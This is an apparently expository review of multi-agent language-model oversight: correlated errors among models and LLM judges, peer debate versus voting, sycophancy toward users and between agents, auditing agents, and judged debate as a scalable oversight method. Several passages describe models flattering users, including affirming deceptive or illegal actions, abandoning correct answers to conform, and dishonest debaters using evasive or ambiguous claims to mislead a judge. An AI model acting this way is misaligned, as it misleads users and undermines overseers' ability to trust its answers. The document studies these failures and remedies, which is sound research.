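Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would give the same answer if each sampled one from the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models that each keep their average probability of being right and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right 70% of the time on four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 / 3, or 0.52. If they actually agree 76% of the time, κ is (0.76 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A score of 0 means they agree no more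 than independent models would, and the maximum is 1.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both test collections, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. The models were all available by early 2025 and the questions were all multiple choice, but the later figures from Hossain and colleagues suggest that the problem persists.

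Similarity also biases a model that grades others, because it takes mistakes it would have made itself for right answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%).

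Using a different kind of model may not solve this. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They compared these with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 judgments that people had also made, such as grades for essays and ratings of chatbot replies. For each of seven sets of graded ratings, they took the 12 errors in which Jev was most confident. The language models repeated Jev's wrong verdict in 242 of 252 cases (96.0%). Rao and Callison-Burch would have expected 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that verdict on comparable items. For the Decider's errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often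 (94.8%).

Some of these errors may be mistakes by the people who supplied the labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items rated by several people, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The 96% is therefore weaker evidence about clear-cut mistakes than it looks. Either way, juries that took the median verdict never beat the most accurate single judge by a statistically clear margin. A second opinion also helped least where Jev was most confident, which is where a cost-saving system would accept Jev's verdict without one. Like juries, safeguards that require several agents to approve a risky action depend on the agents being independent.

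### Peer debate, round by round

If separate votes carry less evidence than they appear to, agents might do better by reading one another's reasons. In peer debate, each agent first answers alone, as in a plain vote. In each later round, every agent receives the question again, along with its own previous answer and those of the other agents it can see, and all agents update at the same time. The debate ends with a vote, so with zero rounds of discussion it is the same as plain voting.

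Choi and colleagues separated the effects of voting and discussion on seven test sets covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, common sense and which of two replies people prefer. They used five copies of one model. In one arrangement every agent read every other agent's answers, in a sparse one each agent read only some of the others', and in a centralised one a single agent combined everyone's answers in each round. The table gives average accuracy.

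| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| All read all, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| All read all, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Sparse, 2 rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Centralised, 2 rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Plain voting had the best average for both models, and longer discussion tended to make results worse. For Qwen, however, the whole difference came from one test set, simple arithmetic. Voting scored 99% on it, while agents that all read one another scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after five, below the 81% that one agent scored alone. Without arithmetic, Qwen averaged 73.4% with two rounds of discussion and 73.2% with voting, while voting still led by about two points for Llama. Overall, discussion usually added nothing to a vote and sometimes lowered accuracy substantially.

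Choi and colleagues found much the same with a larger model on two of the test sets. Giving the agents different personas, such as doctor or psychologist, helped on the medical questions, where discussion reached 84.2% and voting 82.4%. These are small models by current standards, and the tests had short, definite answers.

### Why discussion may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain the pattern with a mathematical model in which each agent resembles an urn of coloured balls, one colour for each possible answer. To answer, the agent draws at random, so its chance of giving an answer equals that colour's share of the urn. After each round it adds one ball for every answer it has read, in the matching colour. (Formally, the agent's belief is a Dirichlet distribution, and adding balls is a Bayesian update.)

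Suppose five agents each begin with 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one, so each is right 70% of the time. If four of the five answers in the opening round are right, every agent ends up with 11 right balls out of 15 and a belief of 73%. If only two are right, the belief falls to 9/15, or 60%. On average 3.5 of the five answers are right, which gives

(7 + 3.5) / (10 + 5) = 0.70,

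exactly where the agents started. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale, and Choi and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer is one under these rules. Discussion can lead a group towards the truth or away from it, but on average each agent's belief stays put.

The proof assumes that each agent's belief in the right answer matches the average belief of the agents it reads, which is true of identical agents that all read one another. It also assumes that agents respond only to how many others gave each answer, so the model leaves out the quality of their arguments and any rechecking of the problem.

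The theorem concerns only each agent's belief, so even a neutral discussion can make the vote less accurate. Because all five agents add the same balls to their urns, their beliefs rise and fall together, which reduces the benefit of voting. In the example, a vote after one round of discussion would be right 82.6% of the time, down from 83.7%. If the agents began with equally accurate but weaker opinions, say 0.7 and 0.3 of a ball, one round would reduce the vote's accuracy to 78%.

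To test the prediction, Choi and colleagues tracked the five agents' average accuracy across rounds and found that it barely changed. This fits the theorem but does not show that agents merely count answers, since gains on some questions could have offset losses on others.

They then tried to steer the discussion toward correct answers. When agents had to keep the right answer once they reached it, accuracy on formal logic after five rounds rose from 50% to 68%. No real system could do this, because it requires knowing the answers in advance. A usable substitute had agents adopt the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. With Qwen, this raised the two-round average from about 73% with ordinary discussion to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

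### Conditions under which discussion helps

In work published in 2026, researchers mostly accept the theorem and look for realistic ways around its assumptions. In Liu and colleagues' model, an agent that has read the others' responses also adds balls that reflect its own critique of them. If the critique favours the right answer more than the agent's present belief does, belief in that answer rises. Suppose each agent in the earlier example adds 5 such balls, on average 4.5 of them for the right answer. Its expected belief becomes (7 + 3.5 + 4.5)/20, or 75%. By the same equation, a critique that favours the right answer less than the present belief does lowers belief in it, so the benefit depends on whether agents can tell sound reasoning from unsound.

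In the urn model, even a useful critique has diminishing returns, because the balls added each round are a smaller share of the total. Liu and colleagues show that the gains from a constant advantage may grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The agents also read increasingly similar material, so their answers become more correlated, which weakens the final vote. This would explain why the benefit of discussion often peaks early and then declines. To improve critique, Liu and colleagues train a model on pairs of its own conflicting solutions and reward it for reaching the right answer after reading both. They report that this improves peer debate on competition mathematics.

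In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have each agent attach a confidence score from 0 to 10 to its answer, and the other agents give more weight to confident answers. If confident answers are right more often than hesitant ones, expected belief in the right answer rises. Language models tend to be overconfident, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs with rewards for honest scores and for using other agents' scores well. They also made the starting answers more varied by sampling ten and beginning the discussion with the five that differed most.

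Averaged over the eight reported sets of results, the combination scored 75.1% with Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 72.6% for voting and 69.1% for ordinary discussion. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 70.6%, 68.1% and 66.5%. Discussion accounts for only part of these gains. The agents had trained on several of the same test families, while the vote appears to come from the untrained model. A vote among the trained agents would have been a fairer comparison. The version with varied starting answers and no training scored about one point higher than voting.

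Varied starting answers help because a discussion rarely produces a right answer that no agent started with. With Qwen, choosing the most varied five of ten sampled answers raised the share of questions on which at least one of the five agents started with the right answer from 79% to 91%. However, this selection can take away the majority held by the most popular answer, which is usually right. If seven of the ten answers agree and the other three all differ, the most varied five include the popular answer only twice. The agents then have to reach through discussion the answer that a vote of all ten would have given them. Without any selection, the link between initial variety and the benefit of discussion was real but very weak, with correlations of 0.07 and 0.02.

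Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, turn this into an accounting rule much like the one for critics. Let V be the share of questions that the initial vote gets right, H the share on which some agent has the right answer but is outvoted, and M the share on which no agent has it. Discussion then changes accuracy by

H·R + M·I − V·L,

where R and I are the shares of the H and M questions that it puts right, and L is the share of the V questions that it spoils. Suppose V is 70%, H is 12% and M is 18%. If discussion rescues 40% of the outvoted answers, finds 5% of the missing ones and spoils 5% of the good ones, accuracy rises by 2.2 points. If it spoils 10%, accuracy falls by 1.3 points.

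In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions from a range of academic subjects. At the start, the majority vote was right on 72.3% of the questions, and at least one agent was right on 84.0%. After five rounds of discussion, both figures were 76.3%. Some right answers that had been outvoted at first had won the vote, and the rest had disappeared, so no right answer was still in the minority. An overseer who saw only the final round would find few disagreements to investigate, even though the agents had found right answers to more of the questions in the first round. Saving their first answers takes almost no effort and lets the overseer see where they originally disagreed.

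Zhao and colleagues also tested the assumption that agents only count other agents' answers. They showed an agent either correct or incorrect reasoning from another agent, matched in length and with every stated answer removed. In all four combinations of model and test set, the agent favoured the right answer more after reading the correct reasoning than after reading the incorrect reasoning. Counting cannot explain this difference, because neither text stated an answer. Agents can evidently respond to the quality of an argument, at least when experimenters show them one good argument.

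How the final answer is selected can also matter. Zhao and colleagues added a model that reads the answers after the final vote and picks one. This makes peer debate more like judged debate, although the agents don't argue against opponents to persuade the selector. The selector raised accuracy only from 76.1% to 76.5% when applied to the agents' initial answers, but accuracy reached 78.5% when it was applied after the third round. Discussion therefore added about two points beyond the gain from the selector alone. With the other model, OLMo-3-7B, discussion lowered accuracy on a mathematics test, even though some agents had correct answers that the vote had missed.

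Zhao and colleagues' headline comparison is less secure. With Qwen3-4B and about the same computation, ordinary discussion averaged 74.8% and a vote of twenty samples averaged 71.6%. Most of that gap comes from 60 questions on moral scenarios, and without them the averages are 78.3% and 77.5%. The researchers caution that their results do not show that debate is generally better than voting.

If discussion helps only on some questions, a system can reserve it for those. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) have one leading agent answer alone and consult others, one at a time, only when the probabilities behind its answer show that it is unsure. They report accuracy comparable to full discussion, with about 1.3 times as much generated text as a single agent produces. Their proof that this helps assumes that a consulted agent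 has the right answer often enough, that seeing it helps the leader, and that consultation does the leader no harm when no agent has the right answer. The method generates less text than full discussion because it skips confident answers, so a confident mistake never reaches a second agent. Consulting one might not have helped much anyway, given how often other models repeat such mistakes.

### Disagreement in words and in answers

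Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, separates what agents say about disagreement from what they do. The distinction matters to anyone overseeing a peer debate, because agents can argue heatedly without testing one another's views. In the study, groups of two or three models discussed 50 questions of political and social opinion. Some groups were copies of one model, while others mixed models from one family or several. Before each turn, Qian instructed the speaker to be friendly, neutral or hostile. After each turn, Qian recorded how far the agent claimed to agree with the argument it was answering, how far its text expressed agreement, and which answer it now held.

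How often agents claimed to agree depended largely on their instructions. They reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly turns and 10–19% of hostile ones, depending on the group. An outside model that saw only the text gave the same rating in 82–92% of cases, so the agents did argue in the hostile turns. Yet in two-member groups agents switched answers on only 4–5% of turns, and in every type of group more than 92% of final answers matched the agent's first answer.

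Most switches came from agents that openly yielded. When one agent mildly disagreed and the other replied with strong agreement, the second agent switched every time in groups from a single model family and 55% of the time in mixed groups. Agents that replied with mild disagreement switched at most 3.1% of the time.

An objection can have smaller effects on a model even when its answer stays the same. In the two models whose internal probabilities Qian could read, the probability of the chosen answer barely moved after an objection. But one of them, Qwen3.8-27B, lowered its rating of its earlier argument from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases.

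Opinion questions have no right answer, so these results do not show whether the agents were stubborn or sensible. Agents working on mathematics have more reason to change their answers, and those of Zhao and colleagues did converge. But Qian's hostile agents argued because they were instructed to, and would have produced much the same transcript whether or not anyone's view might change. The answers recorded before the discussion and after each turn are better evidence than the transcript of what the discussion changed.

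## Sycophancy toward users and between agents

The usual test for sycophancy toward a user is to ask a model the same question with and without the user's opinion, and measure how often it switches to the user's answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 multiple-choice questions right. An experimenter repeats those 80, adding each time that the user believes a particular wrong option. If the model switches to the user's option on 20 of them, its sycophancy rate is 25%. Switches to a different wrong option don't count, because they don't match the user's opinion. A model's answers can also vary between runs without any pressure, so the experimenter has to remove that randomness or measure it by repeating the question without the opinion.

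Pucci and Ranaldi (2025), in *Advancing Oversight Reasoning across Languages for Audit Sycophantic Behaviour via X-Agent*, ran this kind of test on GPT-4o and four models with about 8 billion parameters. The sycophancy rate was 30–46% on mathematics, 62–72% on multiple-choice questions from academic subjects, 80–92% on questions about disputed territories, and 89–95% on questions of opinion, which have no correct answer. These rates may be too high, because Pucci and Ranaldi describe the added text as instructing the model to endorse the user's view, so some of the changes could be obedience to that instruction. The models are also old by now.

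Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. The Decoder reproduces one case, in which someone asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit said that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate. The 49% figure doesn't measure how often a user's opinion changes a model's answer, so it can't be compared with the rates above. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility and repair their conflicts with others.

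### A second agent that checks for deference

The simplest check is a second agent that answers without seeing the user's opinion. At the online shop, the developer thinks the discount code is causing the double charges. The second agent gets the complaint and the logs, but not the developer's theory, and reports where it thinks the fault is. If it names the payment step while the coding agent is rewriting the discount code, the shop has a disagreement to investigate. A copy of the coding agent is the best choice, since a different model might disagree only because it is better or worse at finding bugs.

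Deciding what to hide is difficult. If the developer had also seen the discount code fail a test, that failure would be evidence, and an agent that wasn't told about it could reach the wrong answer. Agreement between the two agents also doesn't prove that an answer is sound, because a copy will repeat many of the original's honest mistakes.

Pucci and Ranaldi's X-Agent audits the conversation instead. Its auditor, Qwen3-32B, reads the user's question and the model's answer, then questions the model for three rounds. The questions cover the evidence for the answer, its assumptions, other possible explanations, and whether any part of it merely follows the user. The auditor then gives its own final answer. In a further stage, the same auditor reads the whole exchange, explains where the model deferred to the user, and proposes a correction, sometimes after searching the web or a set of documents.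 It has no access to the correct answers. Judged debate inspired the design, but X-Agent has no opposing debater, so the auditor is closer to a critic that can overrule the agent it reviews.

The table gives results for the questions on which each model had shown sycophancy.

| Model | Accuracy without the user's opinion | Accuracy with it, before audit | Accuracy after audit | Answers that stopped following the user |
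|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 46.5% | 92.4% | 95.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 72.4% | 51.7% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
| R1-Llama-3-8B | 83.6% | 55.3% | 85.2% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.0% | 59.9% | 84.7% | 95.4% |
| R1-Qwen3-8B | 83.7% | 59.9% | 88.0% | 96.8% |

The last column makes the results look better than the accuracy figures do because it counts any answer that no longer follows the user, including a new wrong one. With Llama-3-8B, 94% of answers stopped following the user, but only 72% were right after the audit. The "before" column is puzzling because a model that had adopted a wrong opinion on every question would have had an accuracy of zero.

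Reduced sycophancy may also explain less of the gains than it seems to. Removing a model's deference should at most restore its original accuracy, yet four of the five models ended above it. The auditor probably supplied some correct answers itself, as it was much larger than four of the models and could look things up. Testing Qwen3-32B alone on the plain questions would provide a useful comparison. The table also includes only questions on which the model had already deferred, so its figures don't measure how often the auditor would persuade a model to abandon a correct answer. Pucci and Ranaldi do report improvements on the complete question sets, where such mistakes would have lowered accuracy.

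X-Agent's reported limitations include added delay and expense. One way to avoid running an audit every time is to train the model on the auditor's explanations. After this training, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on new mathematics questions that included a misleading opinion rose by 16.6 points to 56.8%, matching its accuracy without the opinion.

### Deference between agents

Training that rewards models for answers people like is a likely cause of sycophancy toward users. In a peer debate, a model usually receives the other agents' answers through the same channel as a user's messages, so it may well be sycophantic toward those agents too.

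Disagreement collapse is a group's failure to agree on a right answer that some member started with. Because it describes the whole group, Yao and colleagues add two measures for individual agents. The "negative agreement rate" is how often an agent gives up a correct answer while the group disagrees. For the "sycophancy score", another model, GPT-5-mini, reads the exchange and rates the agent from 0 (independent reasoning) to 100 (pure echoing).

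The groups had two or three agents, built from Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B or both. When two copies of Qwen discussed common-sense questions for five rounds, 82% of their disagreements collapsed, and the pair's accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 85.5% for one agent alone. When Yao and colleagues added a judge that read the debate and chose one of the agents' answers, the collapse rate fell to 41% and accuracy rose to 86.7%. Part of the fall is due to how collapses are counted, because two agents who still disagree at the end count as a collapse, while a judge has to choose. The judge's 41% is also not far below the 50% expected from picking at random between two opening answers when one of them is right.

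If a sycophantic debater gives up the right answer, a judge who can only choose among the debaters' answers can't recover it. A sycophantic judge can go wrong even when the right answer is still available. The sycophancy score had a correlation of 0.64 with the collapse rate among judges, and 0.90 with the negative agreement rate among debaters. Yao and colleagues conclude that debaters who abandon right answers mostly do so by echoing others. But GPT-5-mini was instructed to look for agents that changed their answers to match the group, so a debater that switches often is likely to score high on both sycophancy and negative agreement. This makes the correlation weak evidence about why agents switch.

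Larger groups did better. On harder academic questions, three-agent groups without a judge beat the best single agent by 2 to 7 points, although voting alone might have produced some of that gain.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) compared groups' votes before discussion with their votes after two rounds of it. They formed ten groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the much weaker Mistral-7B, some with one model and some mixed. Each group answered 100 questions from each of three test sets, with five repetitions. Accuracy fell after discussion in 21 of the 30 comparisons, including all ten on common-sense questions. The largest drop, from 40% to 28%, was on general-knowledge questions in the group with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents. The group with two Llama agents and one Mistral agent fell from 51.8% to 43.6% on the same questions,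 so having a majority of the stronger model did not prevent a drop.

Some mixed groups improved. A group of one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Llama agents went from 88.4% to 92.8% on school mathematics, where agents can check each step of one another's working. Many of the smaller gains and losses were within the experiment's margin of error.

Wynn and colleagues also found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Estornell and Liu had described this effect in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), where the minority in a group of similar models tended to join the majority whether or not the majority was right. *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (2026), which simulated how agents come to agree, still found strict majority-following and low stubbornness in the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol. Low stubbornness is useful when the aim is agreement,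 but it can be harmful when one agent has noticed something the others missed.

### Telling pressure from persuasion

An agent that abandons a right answer has not necessarily given in to pressure. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent mistakes. If one agent finds the other two against it, the chance that it is right is

0.7 × 0.3² / (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²) = 0.30.

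The lone agent should switch if the other two answer independently, even though it will sometimes give up a right answer by doing so. But if the other two always answer alike, their agreement adds no evidence, and the chance that the lone agent is right is 50%. Agents built from the same model fall somewhere between these cases. An agent that treats them as independent will switch too readily, and an observer can't distinguish this mistake from a wish to please. The finding that isolated agents switch most often fits both explanations.

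To separate them, researchers need to know what the agents would have done without one another. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave groups of ten identical agents two chances to revise their first answers. In the peer debate, each agent read the reasoning of the other nine. In one control, each agent got the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer, which shows how much an agent changes just because it is asked to think again. In another control, each agent read reasoning about unrelated problems, which tests whether the extra text alone is disruptive. The table gives the accuracy of the final vote.

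| Questions and model | Peer debate | Unrelated reasoning | Own answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| Academic subjects, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| Academic subjects, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |
| Academic subjects, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |

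Revising alone beat peer debate in every row, although the differences for Llama were not statistically significant. Peer debate also used at least twice as many tokens, and sometimes more than three times as many. For Qwen on mathematics, even reading about unrelated problems worked better than reading the other agents' solutions. The unrelated text contained sound reasoning, which may have reminded agents of useful methods.

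Ministral's result on mathematics is the most dramatic in the table but also the least trustworthy. Agents had only 350 tokens for each answer, and Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Ministral's answers grew longer after it read its peers' answers, until many ran out of space before stating a result. They raised the limit for the academic questions but not for mathematics. Answers that were cut off count as wrong, although the cause is the token limit rather than deference to peers.

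The paper's main measure of conformity can also overstate how much agents influence one another, because even agents who never read one another tend to settle on the same answer. Agents gave the most common answer from the previous round up to 85.5% of the time, with the highest rate for Qwen on academic subjects. In that setting, 90.1% of agents agreed at the end of the peer debate and 81.7% agreed after revising alone. Reading one another therefore added about 8 points of agreement. For Llama on mathematics it added 21 points, but accuracy still did not improve.

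The direction of the changes also helps to tell pressure from persuasion, because agents that respond to good arguments should move towards right answers more often than away from them. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, sort discussions by whether the majority was right at the start and at the end. They use "collapse" more narrowly than Yao and colleagues, for a right majority that becomes wrong, and call the opposite change a correction. In one run with three copies of GLM-4.6, discussion turned 6 of 152 right majorities wrong and corrected 5 of 48 wrong ones. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5% and doesn't show how many majorities changed.

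How often a model changes its answer during discussion is a poor guide to how often it loses a correct majority. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B revised their answers at nearly the same rate, about 71% and 73%, but Sonnet lost 2.1% of its correct majorities and Llama lost 8.5%. An overseer who counted only changed answers would have rated the two models as about equally sycophantic.

Across 6,525 discussions among openly available models, Li and colleagues counted 251 collapses and 804 corrections, a gain of 8.5 points over the opening vote. This is a much better result for peer debate than most studies report. In a follow-up experiment on the source of such gains, agents started from the same first answers and either debated or revised privately, seeing only their own previous answer. Across 12 settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when ties counted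 as wrong. When ties instead earned the average credit for a random choice between the tied answers, private revision ranged from 1.6 points worse to 0.4 points better. This suggests that much of the benefit of debate came from breaking ties, and that the agents' answers were otherwise hardly better than the ones they reached alone.

Ties explain most of the difference between the two studies' results. In groups of three, ties are common and discussion resolves them. Bertalanič and Fortuna used groups of ten and broke ties by the agents' stated confidence, so discussion had less to add. Reading other agents' reasoning did not improve answers much more than private revision did in either study.

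Li and colleagues also tested pressure and argument separately, outside any discussion. They showed a model an objection to its answer in four strengths, from weak to very strong, either alone or with the claim that two other agents agreed with it. The argument was the same in both versions, so any extra switching in the second was a response to the number of agents. The claimed agreement tended to increase switching in 21 of 22 models. However, the size of this effect barely correlated with how often a model's correct majorities collapsed in discussion (a rank correlation of 0.02 across 14 models). The overall rate of switching across all eight versions correlated strongly with these collapses (0.86).

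The models that collapsed most were thus the ones that almost any objection could sway. This weakness differs from conformity and may simply reflect low ability, since a model's opening accuracy predicted collapse nearly as well. It is also consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that agents respond to the quality of reasoning even when it contains no stated answer, because an agent can be influenced by arguments and still judge them badly.

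### Remedies and their costs

For the models that Li and colleagues studied, keeping the opening vote and ignoring discussion would have prevented all 251 collapses from a right answer to a wrong one, but it would also have lost all 804 corrections. Ignoring discussion would make sense only if a collapse did at least 3.2 times as much harm as a missed correction. In the shop's case, neither is clearly worse, because discussion could talk three reviewers out of rejecting the faulty payment change or into rejecting it.

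A more selective rule restored the opening majority only when the majority changed in the first round of discussion. It prevented 74 collapses and lost 56 corrections in 1,255 discussions, but all the benefit came from a few models with many collapses. With the other models, it prevented no collapses and lost 7 corrections. Early changes are a useful warning because 59% of all collapses began in the first round, but corrections often begin then too.

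Other remedies try to change how the agents behave. Wynn and colleagues borrowed one from political surveys, in which paying people for correct answers reduces partisan bias. They told agents to maximise a payoff earned for each correct answer. Agents abandoned right answers about as often as before, and in many cases more often. If reading the other agents' responses convinces an agent of a wrong answer, a reward for being right gives it no reason to keep its original one.

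Yao and colleagues wrote eight sets of instructions giving agents different dispositions, from a "troublemaker" who reasons independently and is willing to disagree to a "peacemaker" who seeks harmony even at the expense of accuracy, and tried them in every combination. Groups made up entirely of peacemakers generally did worst. The paper recommends mixing the two types, so that some agents resist while others can still be won over by a better answer. The gains were small. With two copies of Qwen on common-sense questions, the best of 45 combinations scored 83.9%, compared with 83.6% without the instructions and 85.5% for a single agent. With one Qwen and one Llama agent, the best of 81 combinations, a pair of troublemakers, added about one point. Picking the best of so many combinations on the same questions used to score them also exaggerates the benefit. The judge's disposition made little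 difference, with accuracy staying around 86–87% on the common-sense questions.

Telling agents to disagree has a drawback that may not show up in accuracy scores alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna suspect that agents told to object would attack right answers as well as wrong ones, though they did not test this. Qian's experiments suggest a different problem. Agents told to be hostile argued a great deal but seldom changed their answers.

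Restricting what agents see has had mixed results. When each Qwen agent read two others instead of nine, it gave the most common answer 77% of the time on academic subjects, down from 85.5%, but accuracy still never exceeded that of private revision. Designers can also hide which agent wrote each answer, to stop agents deferring to a respected model or favouring their own earlier view. That may help in mixed groups, but agents can still see the size of the majority. The agents in Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment knew their peers only by number, and reading their peers' answers still increased agreement in most settings. They also saw each peer's stated confidence, with the most confident peer listed first, and tended to follow that peer. Removing the confidence scores and shuffling the order would be easy, though Bertalanič and Fortuna leave the effect of the order to future work.

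In *CONSENSAGENT*, Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang (2025) adjust the agents' instructions during the discussion, based on how the agents interact. They argue that sycophancy wastes computation as well as reducing accuracy, because agents that reinforce one another's responses need extra rounds to reach a consensus. On six sets of reasoning questions with three models, they report higher accuracy than both a single agent and ordinary peer debate, without a loss of efficiency. However, better instructions can also help agents solve the problems themselves, so higher accuracy alone does not show that the agents became less sycophantic. The natural control would be to give each agent the same improved instructions and have it revise its answer privately.

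Private revision is also the baseline that other remedies should outperform when a designer has a limited budget. On the academic questions, Qwen used about 6,200 tokens per problem with private revision, compared with 17,400 with peer debate, and was 6 points more accurate. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single agent ten times the usual space to work through a problem and check its answer. It did about as well as the ten-agent discussion or better, with a fraction of the compute.

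## Debate before a judge: rules and theory

In the peer debates described so far, agents were free to agree, and many gave up right answers. Judged debate removes the reward for agreeing, because one agent gains only if the other loses. In the game that Irving and colleagues set out, each agent chooses and states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. The two then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit, before the judge picks a winner. Once training has taught the agents to win by being right, a user can take an agent's answer without running the debate.

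The judge has little to assess because a debate follows a single line of argument, so the agents don't have to list every merit of each option. In one of Irving and colleagues' examples, one agent recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other recommends Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. If the first agent then abandons Alaska and proposes Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was already a sufficient counterargument to Alaska.

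### Finding one false figure among 1,024

Suppose the online shop has charged 1,024 customers twice and wants to know how much it owes them. The true total is £51,200, but one debater, the claimant, says it is £51,300. The other, the challenger, disputes this. The judge has time to look up only one customer's charge.

The claimant must split the list into two halves of 512 figures and state a total for each. The judge checks that these add up to £51,300. Since the true totals add up to £51,200, at least one stated total must be false. Suppose the claimant gives £25,400 for the first half, which is right, and £25,900 for the second, which is £100 too high. The challenger has added up the figures itself, so it picks the second half. The claimant must now split that half into two groups of 256, and again at least one total must be false.

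After ten splits, only one figure is left. The claimant may by then have said that a certain customer is owed £140. The judge looks up the charge, finds that it was £40, and rules against the claimant. A claimant that started with the right total could have given right totals at every split, leaving the challenger no wrong total to attack. The claimant's best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start. The judge does ten additions and one look-up, and doubling the length of the list adds only one more split.

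### From halving to PSPACE

A patient judge could add up 1,024 figures without help, so the method matters more when a list is too long to write down. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes among all numbers of up to n binary digits. There are 2ⁿ such numbers, but n splits reduce the dispute to one number, which the judge can quickly test.

Their general theorem is that for any problem in the complexity class PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by both debaters leads to the right answer. A judge runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. PSPACE is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory limited in the same way, even if the computation takes exponentially long.

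Halving gives the intuition. Because the computer's memory is limited, a debater can describe everything in it at a given moment in a reasonably short statement. The claimant describes the memory halfway through the computation, and the challenger says which half contains an error. A computation of 2ⁿ steps shrinks to a single step after n rounds, and the judge checks that step. The formal proof relies on a known way of writing any PSPACE question q as a series of alternating choices:

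∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ … H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

Here H is the judge and each x is a statement by one of the debaters. The formula is true if the claimant can make an opening statement and then answer whatever the challenger replies, round after round, so that the judge finally answers yes. With one statement and no opponent, the formula covers only NP, the set of questions for which a "yes" has a proof that is easy to check.

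The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe it as an analogy and don't expect real systems to decide every problem in PSPACE. The theorem does show that, in principle, debate can let a judge with limited time decide questions the judge couldn't answer alone.

### What the argument takes for granted

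Debate works in practice only if a lie is harder to defend than to refute, the honest debater can find the flaw in it, and the judge can recognise that flaw.

In the shop's case, lying is hard because an error in the total has to reappear in one of the parts. Errors are easier to hide in ordinary language. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which dishonest debaters gave evasive answers, or used an ambiguous phrase and chose its meaning later. One of its remedies is cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute, so it can't tailor its answer to the dispute.

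Debate needed another rule for uncertain claims. Suppose the honest debater correctly gives a statement a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the forecast closer to the outcome wins, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead use a logarithmic score and train debaters to maximise their average score. The dishonest debater then scores about 0.02 more than the honest one when the statement is true and about 5.3 less when it is false, which averages to 0.09 less.

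The judge may also fail to recognise a flaw. Irving and colleagues note that people tend to accept arguments for things they already believe. A step may also involve concepts unfamiliar to the judge, or a conclusion may depend on weighing many pieces of evidence. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

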